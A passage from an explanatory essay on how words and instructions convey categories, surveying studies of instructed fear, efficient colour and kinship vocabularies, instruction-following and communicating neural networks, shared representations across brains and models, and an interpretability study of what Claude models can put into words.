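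In 2001 Elizabeth Phelps and colleagues scanned people's brains during a task of this kind and found more activity in the left amygdala, a small structure deep in the brain, when the threatening square appeared. According to *Words as cultivators of others minds*, people with amygdala damage don't develop the usual sweating response to a square that comes with real shocks. Instruction may therefore involve some of the same brain processes as experience. The link is uncertain, though, because *Robust BOLD Responses to Faces But Not to Conditioned Threat* found clear amygdala activity when people saw faces but not when they saw something that had come with a shock.

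In *Do CS-US Pairings Actually Matter?*, Raes, De Houwer and colleagues (2014) tested whether real shocks add anything to a warning. They showed 32 students three snowflake patterns and told them that two would sometimes be followed by a shock and the third never would. In a practice phase, one of the two threatening patterns came with real shocks. The other came with a picture of a lightning bolt, which the students were told to treat as a stand-in for a shock. The researchers then announced that all shocks would be real from then on, but gave none.

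The students expected shocks about equally after both threatening patterns, and they sweated by similar amounts. At first, however, they reported more fear of the pattern that had come with shocks than of the one they had only been warned about. With only 32 people, the study could have missed a small difference in sweating.

Every student had felt the shock before the experiment began, so the warning connected a new pattern to a pain they already knew. Words can also describe a danger nobody has met. Andy Field and colleagues told children about Makis, a twelve-foot monster with huge sharp fangs, and the children came to fear and avoid it. But those children presumably knew what "huge" and "sharp" meant, just as Harnad's reader had to recognise horses and stripes before she could learn about zebras from a sentence.

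Experience and instruction together can also have a stronger effect than either alone. Children aged six to eight became more afraid of an unfamiliar animal when they were given a threatening description of it before a bad encounter than when they had only the description or only the encounter. A similar study in adults did not find this extra effect.

### Why do words divide the world where they do?

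A speaker can pass on a category most easily if the language has a word for it, and languages differ in which words they have. Vietnamese, for instance, has different words for an aunt depending on whether she is the elder or younger sister of one's mother or father. Many linguists explain these differences as different ways of balancing the same trade-off, in which a larger vocabulary lets speakers tell listeners more but is more complex.

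In 2018 Noga Zaslavsky, Charles Kemp, Terry Regier and Naftali Tishby applied the information bottleneck to colour words. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* sets out their model. A speaker sees one of 330 colour chips from an earlier worldwide survey of colour words. Her perception is slightly blurred, so what she has in mind, M, is a probability distribution centred on the chip. She says a word, W, and the listener tries to work out which chip, U, she saw. The complexity of a vocabulary is the amount of information its words carry about M. For any level of complexity, the best vocabulary gives the listener the most information about U.

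A small case shows what this favours. Suppose there are four equally common shades in a row from green to blue, and a speaker who sees one of them may take it for a neighbour. She gives each neighbouring shade a probability of one quarter and the shade she saw the rest. With two words, she can divide the shades equally in three ways:

| Shades under each word | Complexity | Information about the shade |
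|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2; 3 and 4 | 1 bit | 0.59 bits |
| 1 and 4; 2 and 3 | 1 bit | 0.19 bits |
| 1 and 3; 2 and 4 | 1 bit | 0.09 bits |

All three vocabularies are equally complex, but the one that groups neighbours tells the listener most.

Zaslavsky and colleagues found that real colour vocabularies come close to the best possible trade-off. Researchers have since applied the same method to pronouns, tense markers, and words like "this" and "that". They also found that Nafaanra, a language of Ghana and Côte d'Ivoire, gained more and finer colour words over 40 years while staying close to the optimum. Without some pressure towards efficiency, it might have drifted away.

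There are three reasons to doubt that efficiency explains so much. The measure of complexity often doesn't rise when a language gains exact synonyms, even though speakers then have more words to learn. It also doesn't depend on the shape of a category, as the three equal scores in the table show. And the preference for neighbouring shades comes entirely from the blur that the researchers build into the meanings. However, one study found that efficiency distinguishes real colour vocabularies from hypothetical ones better than category shape does.

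The model also requires an assumption about how often people need to mention each colour. Researchers have often estimated this from naming data, which risks circularity because the model is meant to explain how people name colours. An estimate from word frequencies in English text worked equally well, so the risk may be small. But both approaches assume that these needs are the same for speakers of every language, and people in a fishing village may need to mention blue more or less often than people in a textile town.

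Le, Lindeman and Alhama (2025), in *On the Optimality of Kinship Naming*, tried to remove some of these assumptions. They estimated needs separately for English, Dutch, Spanish and Vietnamese from how often each kind of relative appears in text. Because people rarely mistake one relative for another, they left out the blur. They also allowed the listener to misjudge what a word means:

information lost = H(U) − complexity + listener's misjudgement

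H(U) is how uncertain the listener is before hearing the word. If a speaker may mean an elder brother, younger brother, elder sister or younger sister, all equally likely, H(U) is 2 bits. The words "brother" and "sister" carry one of those bits and lose the other, while four separate words carry both. If the listener interprets the words correctly, both vocabularies are optimal.

Without blur, any consistent vocabulary is optimal as long as the listener knows how speakers use it, even one with a single word for "elder brother or younger sister" and another for "younger brother or elder sister". Le and colleagues report that pairs of neural networks also reach near-optimal naming systems when they play a game about 32 relatives. By this measure, the result shows that the listening network learned to interpret the speaking one, but it can't explain why languages prefer "brother" to "elder brother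 or younger sister".

### Following instructions for a new task

A vocabulary can also convey instructions for doing something new. Riveland and Pouget (2024), in *Natural language instructions induce compositional generalization in networks of neurons*, trained networks on 50 simple tasks of the kind psychologists give people and animals. In one, the network receives two stimuli at different angles and has to respond in the direction of the stronger one, while another task requires it to choose the weaker one. In other tasks, it has to compare two stimuli presented one after the other, judge how long they last or decide whether they match.

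A language model turned each written instruction into a vector, and trained weights reduced the vector to 64 numbers. A second network received these numbers along with the stimuli and produced the response. Each task had 15 differently worded instructions for training and 5 for testing. The researchers trained networks on 45 tasks, then gave them instructions for the other five and measured how well they performed those tasks on the first attempt.

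| How the network learns which task to do | Accuracy on new tasks |
|---|---|
| An arbitrary code for each task | 39% |
| GPT-2 | 57% |
| Counts of the words in the instruction | 64% |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion weights) | 68% |
| The text half of CLIP | 68% |
| SBERT | 79% |
| SBERT, large version | 83% |
| A hand-made code that lists each task's features | 88% |

The 39 per cent in the first row comes from habits that help with every task, such as waiting for the signal to respond. The best language-based network came close to the one with the hand-made code, although nobody had told it which features the tasks shared. Its accuracy fell sharply when the researchers gave it the instructions for the wrong task, so it was using the instructions. When they withheld several tasks from the same family, the language-based network still scored 71 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the network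 with the hand-made code.

Size mattered less than the kind of language training. GPT-2 XL did only slightly better than a simple count of words, perhaps because words like "stronger" and "weaker" are enough to solve much of the task. SBERT was trained to represent whole sentences, partly on pairs that people had labelled by their logical relation. GPT-2, released in 2019, was trained only to predict the next word, so its score doesn't show what current language models can do.

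Riveland and Pouget then looked at how the networks arranged the tasks. Some tasks present stimuli through two channels, like sight and hearing, and the network must attend to only one. If the networks represent the choice of stimulus and the choice of channel along separate directions, they can place a new task by adding and subtracting familiar ones:

weaker, channel 1 = weaker, channel 2 − stronger, channel 2 + stronger, channel 1

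The large SBERT network had this arrangement both in the 64 numbers that represented the instructions and in the activity of the part that did the tasks. It scored 82 per cent on "weaker, channel 1" without training on it. The network with GPT-2 XL had no clear direction for "stronger" against "weaker" and scored 6 per cent, which suggests that it usually picked the stronger stimulus. Across networks and tasks, cross-condition generalisation performance (CCGP) on a new task had a correlation of 0.61 with accuracy on that task.

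In the SBERT networks, CCGP rose gradually through the layers of the language model. In the others, it rose only in the parts of the network that the researchers had trained on the tasks. SBERT therefore supplied much of the structure, and the rest of the system only had to connect it to action. The instructions also changed how single units responded. One unit preferred a certain direction when the instruction was to respond towards a stimulus and the opposite direction when it was to respond away from the stimulus, even though the network had never trained on the second task.

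### Telling a partner what to do

People can also work out a task by trial and error and then explain it. Riveland and Pouget had their networks do this in three steps:

1. A network attempts a task without instructions and receives feedback on its responses. Its weights stay fixed. Only the 64 numbers that would normally come from an instruction change, until it does the task well.
2. Another network, trained to turn the first network's activity into sentences, writes an instruction.
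3. A partner network with different weights reads the instruction and attempts the task.

Fifty-three per cent of the written instructions were sentences that weren't in the writing network's training data. The researchers compared passing on these written instructions with copying the 64 numbers straight into the partner network.

| What the partner receives | Partner has trained on the task | Partner has not |
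|---|---|---|
| A written instruction | 93% | 78% |
| The copied numbers | 31% | 28% |

A partner network scored 63 per cent using the written instruction, even when neither it nor the first network nor the writing network had trained on the task.

The copied numbers did badly, even though they contained everything the first network used, because each network had learned its own way of turning instructions into 64 numbers. The seventeenth number might help to encode "weaker" in one network and "channel 2" in the other. English worked because both networks had learned the same instructions through the same language model. The experiment therefore compares a shared code with an unshared one, and doesn't show whether words are inherently better than numbers.

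In *Emergence of Symbols in Neural Networks for Semantic Understanding and Communication*, Chen, Guo and Yu (2023) train networks to decide whether a photograph belongs to a category, such as "bee" or "bicycle". A list of 20 numbers specifies the category, and training adjusts these numbers along with the network's weights. Two networks trained separately end up with different lists for the same category, but one network can use the other's list after it is translated.

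The researchers trained one network on 100 categories and another on 99 of them. They trained a small translation module on the lists for the 99 shared categories. When this module translated the first network's list for the hundredth category, the second network could usually recognise that category, though it had never trained on it. Both networks started from the same pretrained image-recognition network, which probably made translation easier.

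A fairer version of Riveland and Pouget's comparison would therefore train a translator on the 64-number codes for tasks that both networks know, then use it to translate the code for a new task. Words might still have an advantage, because a sentence leaves out anything specific to the first network's numbers.

### Networks that invent their own signals

The instructions in those experiments were in English, which already had the structure the networks used. To find out where such structure comes from, researchers let networks invent a signalling system. In a typical game, a *sender* sees an object and produces a string of symbols that mean nothing at first. A *receiver* sees only the string and has to pick the object out of several. Training rewards both when the receiver is right.

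The resulting systems work, but they often differ from human languages. In *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks*, Galke and Raviv (2024) review three differences and the changes that removed them.

People use short words for things they mention often. The networks tended to use the longest messages available, because longer strings are easier to tell apart. With ten symbols, there are ten messages of length one but a thousand of length three. When long messages were penalized and receivers were trained to guess as early as possible, the networks also used shorter messages for more frequent things.

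Human languages also build messages from reusable parts, as in "small cats". Networks developed this structure only some of the time. The most reliable remedy was to periodically reset some networks to random weights, so that new learners had to pick up the system, as children do. This probably worked because newcomers learn a system of regular parts faster than a list of unrelated strings, so the regular parts survive.

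The third difference is that larger groups of people created more systematic languages in experiments, but larger groups of networks didn't until the networks differed from one another or each network both sent and received messages.

Researchers have disagreed more about whether structure helps a network handle new cases. In 2020 Rahma Chaabouni and colleagues found that every pair of networks with a structured language could describe new objects well, but many pairs with unstructured languages could too. Henry Conklin and Kenny Smith later traced part of this result to the measure of structure. The measure is based on whether similar meanings have similar messages, so it gives a low score to a regular language that has several words for the same thing.

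*Deep neural networks and humans both benefit from compositional language structure* (Galke, Ram and Raviv, 2024) avoided the problem of invented systems by giving networks ten small languages that groups of people had created in an earlier experiment. Each language describes four shapes moving in various directions. In the least regular languages, the same shape might be "kuim" when it moves one way and "goom" when it moves another. In the most regular ones, all the labels for a shape share a part, as in "fest-ii" and "fest-ui".

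GPT-3.5 learned the languages from examples in its prompt, and 1,000 small networks were trained from scratch, 100 for each language. People had already learned the same languages from the same examples. In all three groups, learners of the more regular languages gave new scenes labels that better fitted the ones they had learned. For one new scene in a regular language, a person wrote "wef-ks", while a small network and GPT-3.5 both wrote "wef-kks".

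The measure partly guarantees this result, because an irregular language has no pattern to extend. Two other findings are more informative. The small networks also learned the existing labels of regular languages faster and more accurately than those of irregular ones. And different networks that had learned the same regular language tended to invent the same label for a new scene, even though they had never communicated. A shared structure therefore lets learners agree on cases that none of them has seen, just as the woman and her brother would agree about a third mushroom.

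### Similar codes without communication

Minds and networks might also come to share abstractions without exchanging signals, because they learn about the same world. According to the *Platonic representation hypothesis*, separately trained networks arrange things in increasingly similar ways because they recover the same underlying structure. The strong form of the hypothesis is that these arrangements are similar enough for researchers to translate one network's vectors into another's without any matched examples.

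This is possible in principle because distances can identify points. Suppose two maps show the same three unnamed towns, joined by straight roads of 3, 4 and 5 kilometres. The town where the 3- and 4-kilometre roads meet on one map must be the town where they meet on the other, even if the second map is upside down. The method fails if all three distances are the same, so the arrangement must be irregular enough to tell the points apart.

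Until recently, nearly all the evidence for the strong form came from artificial networks. Marcos-Manchón, Jha and Fuentemilla (2026), in *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain*, tested it on brain scans of eight people who had each looked at up to 10,000 photographs, most of them up to three times. They used only photographs that a single person had seen to learn the translations:

1. For each person, they trained an encoder to turn a scan into a vector that stays much the same when the person sees the same photograph again.
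2. They grouped each person's vectors into clusters and matched clusters between people by their distances from one another.
3. From these rough matches, they estimated a rotation that turns one person's vectors into another's, then improved it step by step. A rotation can't stretch or bend the arrangement, so it can succeed only if the two arrangements already have a similar shape.

They tested the rotations on 515 photographs that all eight people had seen. Given one person's vector for a photograph, the rotation picked out another person's vector for the same photograph 78 per cent of the time, compared with 0.2 per cent by chance. Methods that learned from matched photographs reached about 88 per cent, so most of that accuracy was possible without matches.

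This is impressive evidence that people's visual codes have a common shape, but it supports only part of the Platonic hypothesis. The eight people have the same kind of eyes and visual cortex, and they looked at photographs from the same collection, so the common shape could come from their anatomy and the pictures as well as from the structure of the world. Many networks that seem to converge also learned from overlapping data, so their similarity could come from that data too.

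How similar two systems appear also depends on how researchers measure similarity. A common method lists the distances between every pair of items in each system and correlates the two lists. One large difference between groups of items can dominate the result. Suppose one system places a dog, a cat, a car and a van at 0, 1, 10 and 11 on a line, and another places them at 1, 0, 10 and 11. The distances correlate at 0.98, because both systems put animals far from vehicles. But anyone who used the first system's positions to find items in the second would swap the dog and the cat.

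Marcos-Manchón and colleagues' comparisons of encoders on repeated scans of the same person show how widely two measures can disagree. With an encoder based on a language model, distances correlated at 0.56 from one viewing to the next, but the right photograph was identified only 18 per cent of the time. An encoder designed to extract what repeated scans had in common identified 60 per cent, with a correlation of only 0.21. A claim that two systems "converge" should therefore specify whether they share a broad layout or match on individual items. Neither measure shows that the two systems use the shared arrangement in the same way.

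A single model that has learned several languages could also have one internal code for the meaning that "small" and "petit" share. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, list "language-agnostic neurons" among the internal structures that researchers have reported. The consistent directions that Yang, Saxe and Latham found between English words and their translations in Gemma also suggest a shared code. If the direction from English to Spanish is much the same for every word, the model can keep a word's meaning partly separate from its language. But a consistent direction doesn't show that the model reasons with the shared meaning. To test that, researchers could find the activity that represents an operation such as "give the opposite" in English prompts, copy it into French ones, and check whether the model answers with the right French word.

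### What can a model put into words?

A speaker can share only what she can express, and the woman in the wood might well recognise the mushroom's smell without being able to describe it. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar divide in Anthropic's Claude models by trying to find which representations a model is ready to put into words, even if it isn't about to do so.

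Their tool, the *Jacobian lens*, measures how a small change to the vector at one layer would change the model's final vectors, at that position in the text and all later ones. They averaged this effect over 1,000 different texts, which removes uses of a representation that are specific to one context. The result is a grid of numbers, J, for each layer. Leaving out a rescaling step, the lens gives every token a score:

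scores = U J h

Here *h* is the layer's vector, and U is the model's final step from vectors to tokens. A high score for "soccer" means that activity like this tends to make the model output "soccer", immediately or later. At most about 25 tokens are strongly active at once. The *J-space* is the part of the activity that a few such tokens can account for.

In one experiment, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the model answered, the lens showed "soccer". When the researchers swapped the direction for "soccer" with the one for "rugby", the model answered "rugby".

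The lens selects directions that affect the model's output, so that result is almost guaranteed. In a more informative experiment, the researchers split the model's full representation of each of many concepts into the part inside the J-space and the rest. The J-space part accounted for only 6 or 7 per cent of the representation's variance. They then repeated the swap with each part at equal strength. Swapping the J-space part put the new word among the model's five most likely answers 59 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for the rest. That 5 per cent disappeared when they stopped the concept from re-entering the J-space in later layers. Most of what the model represents about a concept therefore has little direct influence on whether the model can name the concept.

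The J-space can also hold things the model isn't saying. When the researchers asked the model to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about a painting, the lens showed "nine" and then "seven" in successive layers. A topic appeared most when the model was told to concentrate on it, less when the model was told to ignore it, and least when the topic wasn't mentioned.

A model can use a category without having its name available. Gurnee and colleagues gave a model a passage in which the next word had to be an adjective. When they asked for the next word, the model correctly supplied an adjective, but the lens never showed "adjective" among the top ten tokens. When they asked for the next word's part of speech instead, "adjective" appeared while the model was reading the same passage. Anthropic reports that a model prevented from using its J-space still speaks fluently, follows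 grammar and recalls simple facts, but loses its more complex abilities. Similarly, people can speak their first language perfectly without being able to state its rules.

The lens covers only concepts that are a single token in the model's vocabulary, so it would miss "cup-shaped base" unless the model represented that idea through words like "cup". The researchers describe ways to extend the lens to phrases, and a better tool may be able to express some of what now counts as outside the J-space.

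Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether changing what a model is ready to say changes what it does. They trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted its work and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted, although they hadn't trained it in that situation. After the training, words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in the J-space while the model worked, and removing them undid most of the improvement.
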